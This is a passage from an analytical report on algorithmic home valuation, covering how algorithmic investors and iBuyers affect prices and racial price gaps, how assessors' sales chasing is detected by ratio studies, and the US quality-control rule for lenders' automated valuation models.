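Three years after a county digitised, average sale prices were about 3% higher than they would otherwise have been. Prices rose by about 5% for homes sold by Black or Hispanic owners and 2% for homes sold by White owners. Before digitisation, minority owners received 5.8% less than White owners of similar homes in the same census block group, an area of about 700 homes. Afterwards the gap was 3.2%. For a home at the average price of $207,000, the gap shrank from about $12,000 to $6,600.

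The gap narrowed to 2.4% in counties that algorithmic investors entered. In counties that digitised but didn't attract them, it was still 5.2%, so better public information alone can't explain the change.

The evidence for the 3% average rise is weaker. It comes from comparing counties, not neighbouring homes, and counties recovered from the 2008 crash at different speeds. Raymond also calculated the margins of error as if neighbourhoods in the same county were unrelated, although their prices tend to move together, so the result looks more precise than it is. Another estimate, which used the quality of each county's old records to predict where algorithmic investors would enter, was a 2.0% rise in average prices. Its standard error was 2.1 percentage points, so it is consistent with no rise or a 6% rise.

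If algorithmic investors did raise the average price by 3%, most of the increase must have come from higher prices paid by other buyers. Algorithmic investors accounted for only 2% of sales, so they would have had to pay about 150% more than everyone else to raise the average that much through their own purchases.

### Bids that raise prices without winning

Suppose two families want the same house, and one would pay up to $205,000 while the other would pay up to $190,000. The first family only has to outbid the second, so it gets the house for about $190,000. If an investor also bids, using an algorithm that sets its limit at $198,000, the first family has to pay slightly more than that. The price is about $8,000 higher, but the sale appears in the records as an ordinary purchase by a family.

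The houses that algorithmic investors do buy could also raise other prices, by serving as comparable sales.

Raymond used the batches of scanned records to separate the effects of competition and higher comparable sales on the racial price gap. Homes with digital records were exposed to algorithmic bids, while homes still on paper mostly weren't. Higher comparable sales would have helped both groups. Among homes bought by families and human investors, the gap narrowed by 3.2 percentage points more for digitised homes than for the others. For homes still on paper, it widened by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points. Competition therefore seems to have mattered more than comparable sales.

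The test doesn't rule out a smaller effect from comparable sales, because the 95% confidence interval for homes with paper records includes a narrowing of the racial gap by up to 1.8 points. Digital records also let property websites value homes more accurately. If their estimates passed the investors' higher prices on to other digitised homes, the effect would look like competition in the test. The test also covers only the racial gap, so it can't show what caused the 3% average rise.

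Competition also affected homes that algorithms value badly. Human investors bought about 25% more of the homes that had sold for much more than their recorded features predicted, presumably because they had qualities missing from the records. Prices of these homes rose by about 7%, although algorithmic investors bought hardly any of them. (The paper's introduction gives a rise of 4% for hard-to-predict homes.)

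### Prices after iBuyers arrive

iBuyers' estimated effect on prices is at least as large as landlords'. This is surprising because iBuyers usually resell houses within months, while landlords take them off the market.

In *Dance with Algorithms*, Chen, Nie and colleagues (2023) used millions of sales from Zillow's data to compare local markets that iBuyers entered at different times. They found that iBuyers raised prices by 4.1% and the number of sales by nearly 16, while the median time to sell rose by about 2.7 days. In states where sale prices aren't public, the number of sales fell instead.

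Buchak and colleagues followed homes that had sold more than once, leaving out those that iBuyers bought. For every percentage point of the market that iBuyers gained in a zip code, prices of these other homes rose by 0.45%. Because iBuyers choose where to buy, the researchers made a second estimate, predicting iBuyers' share from the kinds of houses that had sold in each zip code before the companies arrived. This raised the estimated effect to 1.4% per percentage point.

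| Study | What it compares | Estimated rise in prices | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raymond | Counties before and after digitisation | 3% after three years | Counties may have been recovering at different speeds |
| Chen and colleagues | Markets before and after iBuyers arrived | 4.1% | iBuyers chose where and when to enter |
| Buchak and colleagues, actual share | Repeat sales in zip codes with more or fewer iBuyer purchases | 0.45% per percentage point of iBuyer share | iBuyers chose where to buy |
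| Buchak and colleagues, predicted share | The same, with the share predicted from older sales | 1.4% per percentage point of iBuyer share | Demand for those kinds of houses may have grown for other reasons |

Raymond's 3% rise for about two percentage points of market share is about 1.5% per point, close to 1.4%. The agreement may not mean much, because landlords and iBuyers tend to like the same newer, standard houses. If demand for those houses was already growing, or if landlords were buying them in the same zip codes, the estimate for iBuyers would be too high.

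Buchak and colleagues' market model gives another reason to doubt the measured effect of 1.4% per percentage point of iBuyer market share. At a 4.88% share, that estimate implies that prices rise by nearly 7%, but the model predicts a rise of only 0.8%, less than an eighth as much. The July 2022 version of the paper presents the two results as consistent because it gives 0.8 divided by 4.88 as 1.6 instead of 0.16. The model may leave out something important, such as owners using a cash offer as a minimum price. Still, 7% seems too large a rise for companies that resell nearly every house they buy to cause.

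The studies also differ on how quickly homes sold. Buchak and colleagues found that more homes sold within two weeks where iBuyers were active, while Chen and colleagues found that homes took longer to sell. Both studies suggest that prices rose after iBuyers arrived, but neither reliably estimates how much of the rise iBuyers caused.

### Can one expensive purchase lift a neighbourhood?

A popular claim is that a company that owns many homes in a neighbourhood can raise their value by deliberately overpaying for another, because the purchase becomes a higher comparable sale. Suppose similar homes there are worth $400,000 each and the company pays $440,000 for one. The table gives each comparable sale equal weight and assumes that 15% of any change in estimates passes through to sale prices.

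| Number of comparable sales | Rise in each estimate | Rise in each sale price | Homes the company must sell to recover $40,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $8,000 | $1,200 | 34 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $300 | 134 |
| 100 | $400 | $60 | 667 |

As claimed, one sale can noticeably change the estimates when there are few comparable sales, and in 2019 Zillow showed only four or five on a home's page. But to profit from one expensive purchase, the company would have to sell 34 similar homes before the set of comparable sales changed. If it sold them one after another, the expensive purchase would no longer be among the latest five after five sales. If it listed them all at once, they would compete with each other and push prices down.

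The total gain from selling one home after another is easy to calculate. If the estimate is the average of the last N sales, each sale affects the next N estimates with a weight of 1/N. Its total effect on later prices is therefore a times its own error, where a is the pass-through. Those later prices affect further sales in the same way, so the total gain G satisfies

G = a × ($40,000 + G), which gives G = $40,000 × a / (1 − a).

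At a pass-through of 0.15, all later sales together bring in about $7,100 extra regardless of the number of comparable sales, far less than the $40,000 the company overpaid. The company would break even only if the pass-through were 0.5 and it were the seller in every later sale. Malik and Manzoor estimated a pass-through of about 0.5 for small, cheap homes.

iBuyers' normal business has the opposite effect on comparable sales. Their discount when buying was larger than their premium when reselling, so the two sales of a typical home averaged 1% below the usual price.

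A landlord that borrows against its houses has more to gain, because it can benefit without selling them. If it owns 100 similar homes and the estimates use 20 comparable sales, overpaying by $40,000 for another home adds $2,000 to the estimated value of each, or $200,000 in total. A lender that relied on those estimates might lend more. This is possible in theory, but none of these studies tested whether anyone has done it.

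### Different results on race

Raymond found that minority sellers gained without white sellers losing, but a study of iBuyers by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues at the University of Washington found that white sellers lost more than Black sellers gained. Communications of the ACM's *iBuyers, AI, and Real Estate* reports that the team analysed 50,000 property transfers from 2018 to 2023 in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, controlling for 50 factors. When individuals sold to each other, Black sellers could expect about $36,000 less than white sellers. Compared with a private sale, iBuyers paid Black sellers $4,376 more and white sellers $27,239 less.

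By these figures, a gap of about $4,400 remained when owners sold to iBuyers, and 86% of the narrowing came from lower payments to white owners. The results could also reflect who sells to iBuyers, if the white owners who did were in more of a hurry than other white owners.

Both results could be right, because they measure different prices. Slaughter and colleagues looked at what iBuyers paid, which buy at a discount. Raymond looked at the whole market, where families had to outbid landlords. About 80% of the fall in the racial gap came from prices that owner-occupiers paid. A company can pay its own sellers too little while its bids help owners who sell to someone else.

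In *Attenuating Racial Price Differentials in the Housing Market*, Cheng, Forman and Liu studied about 1.5 million sales from 2004 to 2020 in Phoenix, Atlanta and four Texan metropolitan areas. They compared repeat sales of the same homes and found that Black buyers paid 1% to 4% more than White buyers. The difference largely disappeared when the seller was an iBuyer. Buyers can tour an iBuyer's empty house without meeting the seller, which may leave less room for discrimination. Ordinary house flippers had no such consistent effect, and in Atlanta and Texas, Black buyers paid them substantially more than White buyers did.

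Cheng and colleagues distinguished between the effect of buying from an iBuyer and the effect of iBuyers being active in the area. They found a clear effect of the purchase itself only in Phoenix. In Atlanta and Texas, the change could have come from competition, or from differences between the areas that iBuyers entered and those they didn't.

Yu also found that the Zestimate may reduce racial disparities. All four studies suggest that valuation models can narrow racial price gaps, but a gap can narrow because one group gains or because the other loses.

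### Error, correction or extra demand

Suppose an algorithmic investor pays $200,000 for a house that other buyers think is worth $190,000. If those buyers undervalue it because of the owner's race, the higher price is a correction. If they have noticed a smell from a nearby farm that isn't in the records, it is an error. Raymond expresses the difference as

algorithm's value − human's value = (average value of homes with the same records − this home's true value) − human error.

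The part in brackets is the algorithm's error from incomplete data. Human error is negative when people undervalue a home, so subtracting it raises the total. In the example, the farm adds $10,000 through the part in brackets, while racial bias adds $10,000 through human error. The sale price is the same in both cases and has the same effect on a model retrained on it.

Raymond looked for signs that algorithmic investors had overpaid for minority-owned homes with hidden faults. Overpaying should have reduced their earnings on minority-owned homes, but they earned about the same or slightly more, and didn't spend more on improvements. This is good evidence against large mistakes. However, Raymond measured earnings from resale prices and tax valuations, which algorithmic purchases can also influence, and the next buyer may miss the same fault if it uses similar data.

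Photographs gave a more direct check on condition. Controlling for how homes looked from the outside reduced the racial gap from 5.9% to 5.1%, and adding interior photographs made almost no further difference. But the photographs came from summer 2023 listings and the sales took place before digitisation, so owners could have renovated or neglected the homes in between.

Location may explain more than condition does. Among homes on the same census block (about 30 homes on average), the gap was only 2.9% before digitisation and 1.7% afterwards. Raymond could locate only some homes precisely enough for this comparison, but it suggests that part of the original 5.8% gap reflected differences between blocks.

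Extra demand can also raise prices, even when everyone values homes correctly. Joshua Coven found that institutional investors' demand raised the price of the housing they bought, according to The Sling. Raymond argues that extra demand should raise all prices alike, whereas correcting a bias should raise the prices of undervalued homes more. By that reasoning, the 2% rise for White-owned homes seems to come from demand, and up to three percentage points of the 5% rise for minority-owned homes could come from correcting a bias.

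Accurate predictions don't guarantee fair prices. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, found that rent-setting software helped landlords respond to market conditions. The rents also fitted a model in which landlords using the same software maximised their joint profits, which raised the average markup by $25 per apartment a month. If landlords expect to charge such rents for houses, they can afford to pay more for those houses, and their valuation models' predictions of the higher prices would be accurate.

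The best evidence would come from outcomes that valuation models don't affect. Unexpectedly high repair bills, for example, would suggest that investors had missed faults. Tracking prices after algorithmic investors leave an area would also help. If the racial gap in prices stayed narrow for years, that would support the view that the investors had corrected earlier mispricing. If the gap widened again, their demand was probably keeping it narrow.

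## Property-tax assessment and values adjusted to match known sales

Raymond partly used tax valuations to measure investors' earnings, and those valuations usually come from statistical models too. A tax office can't inspect every home before each reassessment, so assessors use a method called mass appraisal, in which they fit a model to recent sales and use it to value every home in the district, sold or not. In *How Residential Property Is Valued*, the Cook County Assessor's Office gives a hypothetical example in which each extra square foot adds $50 to a home's value, each year of age subtracts $500 and a porch adds $5,000. The office, which covers Chicago and its suburbs, produces hundreds of models, some with more complicated patterns, and compares their estimates with sale prices.

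A home's tax bill depends on its share of the total assessed value. Nobody's share would change if the assessor doubled every value, but if one home's value is too high, its owner pays part of her neighbours' tax.

### How ratio studies check an assessor

Assessors test their values with ratio studies, which divide each sold home's assessed value by its sale price. State governments often run their own as well. The Minnesota Department of Revenue (2026), for example, does so to check assessors' performance and keep values consistent across the state. The usual statistics come from the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO), a professional body whose standards are voluntary unless a state adopts them. IAAO's *Standard on Ratio Studies* (2013) recommends these ranges for houses:

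| Statistic | How to calculate it | Acceptable range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median ratio | The middle ratio when all are ranked | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Coefficient of dispersion (COD) | The average distance of the ratios from the median, as a percentage of the median | 5 to 15, or 5 to 10 where homes are newer or more alike |
| Price-related differential (PRD) | The average ratio divided by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price | 0.98 to 1.03 |

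A high coefficient of dispersion (COD) means that the assessor treats similar homes unequally. A price-related differential (PRD) above 1.03 suggests that assessments are regressive, meaning that cheap homes have higher ratios of assessed value to sale price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes pay too much of the tax.

The PRD range is centred above 1 because chance variation in prices pushes the statistic up. Suppose two identical homes are each worth $300,000 and assessed at that value, but one sells for $270,000 and the other for $330,000. The ratios are 1.11 and 0.91, which average 1.01, while the ratio of the totals is exactly 1. The PRD is therefore 1.01 even though the assessor made no mistake.

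Idaho's 2025 study tested whether each county's values for the main categories of property were too high or too low overall. Categories that failed are subject to equalization, a correction by the state, in 2026 unless a follow-up study finds the new values acceptable (Idaho State Tax Commission, 2026).

IAAO is revising its standard. The May 2026 draft, also called *Standard on Ratio Studies* (IAAO, 2026), makes a new Vertical Equity Indicator the main test of fairness between cheap and expensive homes. The indicator compares the median ratios of the lowest-valued and highest-valued groups, which should be within 10% of each other. IAAO's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the committee was still planning a third draft in July.

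### Sales chasing in six homes

A ratio study can only use homes that sold, and the assessor often knows their prices before setting the new values. Sales chasing means changing a sold home's assessed value to match its price without treating similar unsold homes the same way.

Suppose a district has three pairs of identical homes, and one home in each pair has just sold for exactly what it is worth. The assessor then changes the assessed values of the sold homes to their sale prices.

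| Home | Market value | Assessed value before | Ratio before | Assessed value after | Ratio after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (sold) | $150,000 | $180,000 | 1.20 | $150,000 | 1.00 |
| B (sold) | $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 | $300,000 | 1.00 |
| C (sold) | $500,000 | $400,000 | 0.80 | $500,000 | 1.00 |
| D (unsold, same as A) | $150,000 | $180,000 | 1.20 | $180,000 | 1.20 |
| E (unsold, same as B) | $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 | $300,000 | 1.00 |
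| F (unsold, same as C) | $500,000 | $400,000 | 0.80 | $400,000 | 0.80 |

Before the change, the sold homes have a COD of 13.3%, which is acceptable in an older area, and a PRD of 1.08, which is clearly regressive. Afterwards, the COD is zero and the PRD is 1.00, so the assessments look perfect in the ratio study. The true figures for the unsold homes are still 13.3% and 1.08, but nobody can calculate them without sale prices.

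Sales chasing also creates a new unfairness. If the six owners together owe $35,200 in tax, the owner of home D now pays $3,462, while her neighbour in the identical home A pays $2,885. The new owner of home C pays $9,617, about $1,900 more than the owner of home F.

A COD of zero would look suspicious, because IAAO's 2013 standard treats anything below 5% as a possible sign of sales chasing unless the homes are unusually alike. But an assessor who moved the assessed values of homes A and C only 60% of the way to their sale prices would get a COD of 5.3% and a PRD of 1.03, narrowly passing both tests. In its 2026 draft, IAAO warns that a COD in the acceptable range doesn't rule out selective reappraisal.

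### Tests for sales chasing

The simplest test compares how much the assessor changed the values of sold and unsold homes. In IAAO's example, values rose by an average of 10% for sold homes and 2% for unsold ones, so chasing is the likely explanation. The 2013 standard suggests ignoring differences of up to three percentage points, because even trivial differences can be statistically significant in a large sample. The new draft raises this threshold to 5% and excludes homes that changed physically or whose values changed on appeal.

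This test would miss the chasing in the six-home example. The sold homes' values changed by −16.7%, 0% and +25%, an average of only 2.8%, because the cut for the cheap home largely offset the increase for the expensive one. The median change was zero for both groups. An assessor whose values are regressive but right on average could chase sales without changing the average much. Comparing the whole distribution of changes, which IAAO also suggests, would reveal the difference, since the unsold homes' values didn't change.

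IAAO describes four other tests:

- Compare value per square foot for sold and unsold homes.
- Run one ratio study on sales from before the assessor set the values and another on later sales. If the earlier sales give consistently better results, the assessor probably chased them.
- Count the ratios within two percentage points of the average. If the best COD the market allows is 4%, chasing is likely when 32% or more of the ratios are that close. If the best possible COD is 10%, the threshold is 13%. This test needs at least 30 sales.
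- Build a separate model to estimate what the unsold homes are worth, and compare the assessed values with those estimates.

The second test is the most convincing, because an assessor can't match a price that doesn't exist yet. If that test indicates chasing, the later sales still give a valid result. The separate model is useful only if it doesn't share the assessor's mistakes. IAAO therefore recommends in the draft a different type of model, preferably built by different people who may not know which homes sold.

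Sold homes can also get better values without any deliberate chasing. An assessor may learn of a remodelled kitchen from a listing but miss one in an unsold home. MAAO (2013), the Minnesota assessors' association, points out that even a model applied uniformly to all homes can then value the sold ones more accurately. Minnesota's definition of chasing covers only subjective changes, so an assessor may add a missing bathroom to a sold home's record. Correcting the record seems sensible for the individual home, but it still makes the ratio study too favourable. Overfitting has the same effect, because a very flexible model can partly memorise the prices it was trained on and so value those homes closer to their prices than it values other homes.

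Few assessors have to run all these tests. The Indiana Administrative Code, for example, requires them only to consider using at least one. MAAO's *Selective Reappraisal (sales chasing) Testing through Comparison of Average Value* (2013) says that no single test proves sales chasing.

### Cook County's old and new assessments

Cook County's older problem was regressive assessment. The Chicago Tribune and the University of Chicago examined appeals on more than 2.7 million residential parcels. According to the excerpt in Capitol Fax's *Second in the Tribune's series…* (2017), owners of the cheapest quarter of homes paid nearly $500 a year more than they would have under a fair system. Appeals worsened the assessment statistics every year from 2009 to 2015, because owners in wealthier areas appealed much more often and regularly won large reductions.

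Civic Consulting Alliance's *Residential Property Assessment in Cook County* (2018), a review that the assessor and the county board president requested, found that assessments were more variable and more regressive than industry standards allow. University of Chicago professor Christopher Berry told the county board that five independent studies had found the same bias against cheaper homes, according to Chronicle Media's *Berrios digs in during Cook County Board hearing on property assessments*.

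Cook County voters elected a new assessor, Fritz Kaegi, in 2018. The following April, the Cook County Assessor's Office (2019) published its residential model's code and data, and it has kept them public since. Outsiders can rerun the model and compare its values with the official ones. This comparison could reveal whether staff changed the values of sold homes after the model ran.

The published documentation also discusses sales chasing. According to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, one input is the average price of other sales in the same building over five years, weighted toward recent sales. The office argues that this isn't chasing because the average excludes the sale the model is predicting. It also tests the model on sales that weren't in the training data. The argument is convincing as long as the office calculates the average the same way for sold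 and unsold homes, because a high sale then raises the values of neighbours' homes too.

Berry evaluated Kaegi's results in September 2025, with public data and no funding from the assessor. *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2025) reports his finding that owners of the cheapest 70% of homes paid $1.9 billion less in tax from 2019 to 2024 than they would have under the old system. The office also says all properties are now within 10% of their correct share of the tax. This presumably refers to averages for groups of homes, since no mass appraisal model is that accurate for every home.

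The study was less favourable about accuracy, finding that homes' assessed values were still too low compared with their sale prices, according to The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025). This is a fault, but it is also evidence that sales chasing didn't produce the improvement in fairness, because an office that was moving sold homes' values to their sale prices would have closed that gap.

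Tax bills can still be unfair when a model's values improve. Berry found that a separate appeals body, the Board of Review, shifted 3% to 4% of the tax base onto homes each year by reducing the values of commercial properties. A ratio study of the model's values can't detect this shift, so researchers also need to study the values after appeals.

Accurate values can be unwelcome too. In *Brace For Impact* (2025), Quig and Nitkin reported that assessments had at least doubled for 37,000 homes on Chicago's South and West sides. Experts and county officials attributed this partly to investors buying in some of the last affordable neighbourhoods. The prices investors pay therefore raise tax bills for nearby owners who never sold. If investors renovated the homes before reselling them and the records don't show it, the model may also overvalue neighbouring homes in poor condition. The assessor's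 online tool, described in *Does Location Really Matter* (Cook County Assessor's Office), now shows owners the five sales that most influenced their home's value, which could help them notice such a mistake.

Despite his reforms, Kaegi lost the March 2026 primary to Patrick Hynes, who had left the assessor's office in 2020 frustrated with Kaegi's leadership. *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows 'stability,' detente with appeals board* (Quig, 2026) describes Hynes as the favourite to succeed him.

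### Matching a price and moving a price

Sales chasing and a Zestimate that influences buyers can reduce measured error by the same amount. Suppose a home worth $400,000 is valued at $440,000, an error of $40,000. With a pass-through of 0.6, the estimate raises the sale price to $424,000, and the measured error is $16,000. If the estimate doesn't affect the price, the home sells for $400,000. An assessor who then moves the value 60% of the way to the sale price sets it at $416,000, so the measured error is again $16,000.

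When an assessor adjusts a home's value to match its sale price (sales chasing), the price is still a sound measure of what the home was worth, and the assessed value is more accurate than before. It is a mistake, though, to assume that the values of unsold homes are equally accurate. By contrast, when the estimate moves the sale price, the estimate is still $40,000 too high and the buyer has paid $24,000 too much.

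Comparing assessed values with later sales can reveal sales chasing, in which assessors adjust values to match known sale prices. But the later buyers and sellers could have seen the estimates too, so the comparison can't show whether the estimates influenced the market. The tests used by the International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) all treat sale prices as evidence of market value, and none of them checks for this influence.

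The on-market Zestimate has something in common with both, since IAAO's definition of selective reappraisal includes changes based on a listing price.

### Do official assessments influence prices?

There seems to be little sound evidence on how much published assessments influence sale prices. A high assessment could raise a home's price if the seller asks for more because of it, or because of a Zestimate based partly on it. It could also lower the price, because it means a higher tax bill, which makes the home less attractive to buyers.

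The tax effect could be substantial. At a tax rate of 2%, a $40,000 overassessment costs the owner $800 a year. A buyer who expects the assessor to correct the error after three years should offer about $2,400 less, a pass-through of −0.06. If she expects the error to last forever and discounts future taxes at 5% a year, she should offer $16,000 less, a pass-through of −0.4.

With a negative pass-through, a ratio study slightly exaggerates the assessor's error instead of hiding it. In the three-year case, a $400,000 home assessed at $440,000 sells for $397,600, so the assessment appears to be $42,400 too high when it is actually $40,000 too high. Retraining on such sales would make the next value $2,400 too low. After that, the values would alternate between too high and too low, and the error would shrink quickly.

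The doubled assessments in Chicago don't show which effect is stronger, because the sales that raised the assessments also reflect rising demand. Cook County's public code would allow a better test, like the one that Fu and colleagues based on Zillow's algorithm updates. Researchers could compare homes whose assessed values changed only because the office revised its model and see whether their later sale prices changed too. This would measure the combined effect of the published value and the tax bill.

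## The rules for valuation models in the United States and Europe

Tax offices use valuation models to divide up a tax bill, while mortgage lenders use them to check that a home is worth enough to repay the loan if the borrower can't. US federal regulators have written quality standards for lenders' models, but not for the estimates on property websites or the models iBuyers use to make offers, although these have more obvious effects on prices.

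### Mortgages without an appraisal

US federal banking rules generally require an appraisal for a home loan above $400,000, a limit that regulators raised from $250,000 in 2019. For smaller loans, a bank can use an "evaluation", a simpler estimate that doesn't have to come from a licensed appraiser. In the Appraisal Institute's *Modernizing Mortgage Valuation Practices Consistent with Safety, Soundness, and Consumer Protection* (2026), five appraisers' associations told regulators that, as a result, AVMs and estate agents' opinions now account for a large part of American valuation work.

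Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders and package them for investors, have their own way of skipping the appraisal:

1. The lender submits the loan to the company's underwriting software, with the contract price for a purchase or an estimated value for a refinancing.
2. The company's models, which may include an AVM, test whether that figure is acceptable.
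3. If the figure and the rest of the loan meet its risk limits, the company offers to waive the appraisal.
4. If the lender takes the offer, the submitted figure serves as the home's value.

In 2023 Fannie Mae renamed appraisal waivers "value acceptance" to stop implying that an appraisal was the default. McNamara (2026), in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch*, reported that two lenders were relying on automated waivers and in-house teams to avoid delays and higher fees. A new appraisal report format, compulsory from November 2, 2026, was shrinking an already ageing group of appraisers.

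A lender's estimate affects a sale by limiting the loan. It usually comes after the buyer and seller have agreed on a price, so it can't shape their first idea of what the home is worth the way a Zestimate can. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $430,000 for a home worth that amount. She has saved $43,000, and the lender will lend 90% of the price or of its own valuation, whichever is lower. If its AVM values the home at $410,000, she can borrow only $369,000 and is $18,000 short. She might find another $8,000 and persuade the seller to accept $420,000. An estimate that was $20,000 too low would then have reduced the price by $10,000, a pass-through of 0.5.

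An estimate of $450,000 would have changed nothing, because the lender uses the lower figure. Errors in a lender's valuation therefore tend to lower purchase prices more than they raise them. Silaghi and colleagues assumed the opposite for published estimates, with owners adopting the high ones and disputing the low ones.

With appraisal waivers, by contrast, the model only accepts or rejects a price. Suppose it accepts anything up to 5% above its estimate. If it overvalues a $400,000 home at $430,000, it will accept a price of up to $451,500. This removes a check on overpaying, though it doesn't push the price up itself, and the sale can then raise the estimates of similar homes. An underestimate does less harm here because the lender orders an appraisal. An appraiser might not have stopped the overpriced sale either, because appraisers who have seen the contract price seldom value a home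 below it.

### What the US rule requires

After the financial crisis, Congress ordered quality standards for lenders' AVMs in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Six federal agencies proposed a rule in June 2023 and published the final version in the Federal Register on August 7, 2024, as *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). The rule took effect on October 1, 2025, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators And Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025).

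The rule applies to mortgage originators, who make or arrange home loans, and to secondary market issuers, who turn loans into securities. They must have policies and controls to ensure that their AVMs meet quality standards. These standards must provide for:

1. high confidence in the model's estimates
2. protection against data manipulation
3. efforts to avoid conflicts of interest
4. reviews and tests on random samples
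5. compliance with applicable discrimination law

The first four requirements come from the Dodd-Frank Act. The agencies added the fifth under a clause that let them include other factors they considered appropriate.

The rule sets no maximum error, minimum sample size or testing schedule. Lenders set their own standards according to their size, complexity and risk, because the agencies thought detailed requirements would soon become outdated. Presumably, one lender could reject any AVM with a median error above 5%, another could accept 10%, and both would comply.

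Whether the rule covers an AVM depends on who uses it and for what.

| Use of an AVM | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding whether to make a mortgage | Yes | It is a credit decision |
| Preparing an evaluation for a loan that needs no appraisal | Yes | The evaluation sets the value of the collateral |
| Deciding whether to waive an appraisal | Yes | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac is responsible, not the lender |
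| Changing a loan's terms or cutting a home equity credit line | Yes | Both are credit decisions |
| Helping a licensed appraiser | No | The appraiser must be able to support the value independently |
| Checking a finished appraisal | No | The appraisal has already set the value |
| Monitoring the homes behind existing loans | No | The lender has already made the credit decision |
| Showing an estimate on a property website | No | Nobody is valuing collateral for a mortgage |
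| Pricing an iBuyer's offer | No | The company is buying the home, not lending against it |

The rule covers only the borrower's main home, which can have up to four units. It applies even if the home is a manufactured one that isn't fixed to the land, or if the borrower uses the loan for a business. It doesn't cover holiday homes or other second homes.

### Why websites and iBuyers are outside it

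The last two rows of the table follow from the rule's definition of an AVM as a computerized model that originators and issuers use to value a consumer's main home as security for a mortgage. A website that shows an estimate to the public isn't valuing the home as security for a mortgage. An iBuyer may borrow to buy homes, but an empty house that belongs to a company isn't a consumer's main home.

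The rule can apply to some uses of the same software and not others. Zillow also owns a mortgage lender. If that lender used the Zestimate to decide how much to lend on a home, the rule would cover that use, but it would still not cover the same estimate on Zillow's website. An iBuyer that arranged a mortgage for the buyer of one of its homes would also need quality controls for any AVM that valued the home for the loan.

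Some commenters wanted the rule to cover AVMs that value a consumer's main home for any purpose. Others wanted it to include everyone who uses AVMs in mortgage lending and securitization, and one asked for a definition that would show consumers how uncertain the estimates are. The agencies rejected all these changes, mainly because they went beyond the wording of the Dodd-Frank Act, so covering websites and iBuyers would probably require a new law.

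General consumer law still applies to both, as the FTC's case against Opendoor showed, but it deals with misleading claims. An accurate statement that a Zestimate has a median error of 7.2% against sale prices is unlikely to break that law, even if the Zestimate helped move those prices.

### What lenders and consumer advocates wanted

The agencies received about 50 comments from banks, credit unions, appraisers, AVM developers, nonprofit advocacy groups and others. The Federal Register notice summarises the arguments without naming the commenters. Most supported letting lenders design their own controls. A minority wanted common standards for testing, or a standard score for how confident a lender can be in each estimate. One commenter said that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is large or small.

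Small lenders mainly objected that they can't inspect the models they use. They buy estimates from vendors who keep their data and methods secret, and they lack the bargaining power to make the vendors disclose more. Some wanted the rule to apply to the vendors instead, and one commenter proposed exempting loans of up to $400,000 that the lender keeps. The agencies refused, because the law has no exemption for small lenders. A lender may use a vendor's tests if it has suitable procedures for judging them, but it shouldn't rely only on the vendor's assurances.

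This objection has some merit, since a lender that makes 40 loans a year can't learn much about a model from its own results. Several commenters proposed that an independent nonprofit test AVMs for accuracy and racial bias, which would have let small lenders share the cost. The agencies said that such an organisation could be useful and that lenders were free to use one, but they did not set one up.

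The fifth requirement, on discrimination, was the most disputed. Supporters said models trained on past sales can reproduce past discrimination. One wanted lenders to test for disparate impact, where a practice unintentionally disadvantages a protected group. Another wanted the government to release data on individual appraisals so that outsiders could test AVMs too. Opponents said that existing law already banned discrimination, that there was little documented bias in AVMs, and that community banks might give up AVMs for slower and more expensive appraisals.

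An AVM doesn't use the owner's race, which removes one source of bias, but it can still give lower values to homes in neighbourhoods where discrimination has lowered prices. Comparing its estimates with sale prices might not reveal this. If discrimination lowers a home's sale price from $200,000 to $190,000 and the model estimates $190,000, its measured error is zero.

One commenter argued that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac should have to show borrowers any valuation behind an appraisal waiver. The agencies said this was outside the scope of the rule. Disclosure would help a buyer who is about to overpay, but if she still had time to renegotiate, another automated estimate could influence the price.

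### Would random testing reveal an effect on prices?

Random sampling stops a lender or vendor from testing a model only on homes it values well. It can also reveal outdated records or poor performance in a particular area. But it can't correct for any effect the estimates have already had on sale prices.

Suppose a model's typical error is 10% and buyers and sellers see its estimates, with a pass-through of 0.15. A random sample of 100 sales would give a typical error of about 8.5%, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 sales would reduce the standard error to 0.06 points, but the measured error would still be about 8.5% rather than 10%.

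Lenders' estimates are less visible than Zillow's, so their pass-through is probably lower for most sales. However, a test can overstate the accuracy of a lender's model even if nobody in the sample saw its estimates. For example, if public records omit a remodelled kitchen, the lender's model and the Zestimate both undervalue the home. If the Zestimate then lowers the sale price, the price also moves closer to the lender's estimate.

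Let a be the Zestimate's pass-through and ρ the correlation between the two models' errors. If both models have the same typical error, the lender's measured error is its true error multiplied by

√(1 − 2aρ + a²).

The table shows the result for a true error of 10%.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Measured error if a = 0.15 | Measured error if a = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.1% | 11.2% |
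| 0.5 | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| 0.8 | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 5.0% |

The test therefore favours models that make the same mistakes as the Zestimate. Suppose a lender is choosing between two AVMs at a pass-through of 0.15. One has a true error of 9.5%, unrelated to the Zestimate's error, and the other has a true error of 10%, with a correlation of 0.8 with the Zestimate's error. The test will show an error of about 9.6% for the first and 8.8% for the second, so the lender will choose the less accurate model. If many lenders choose this way, their models will become more like the Zestimate and less useful as a check on prices that the Zestimate has influenced.

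Waivers add a different problem, because the model selects which loans get them. Suppose contract prices vary around the model's estimates with a standard deviation of 10%, and the model waives the appraisal whenever the price is no more than 5% above its estimate. It then waives the appraisal for 69% of purchases. The median gap between price and estimate is 6.7% for all purchases but only 4.5% for those with waivers, because purchases priced far above the estimate don't get one. A fair sample would need to include the loans without waivers, but the rule doesn't specify which loans a sample must come from.

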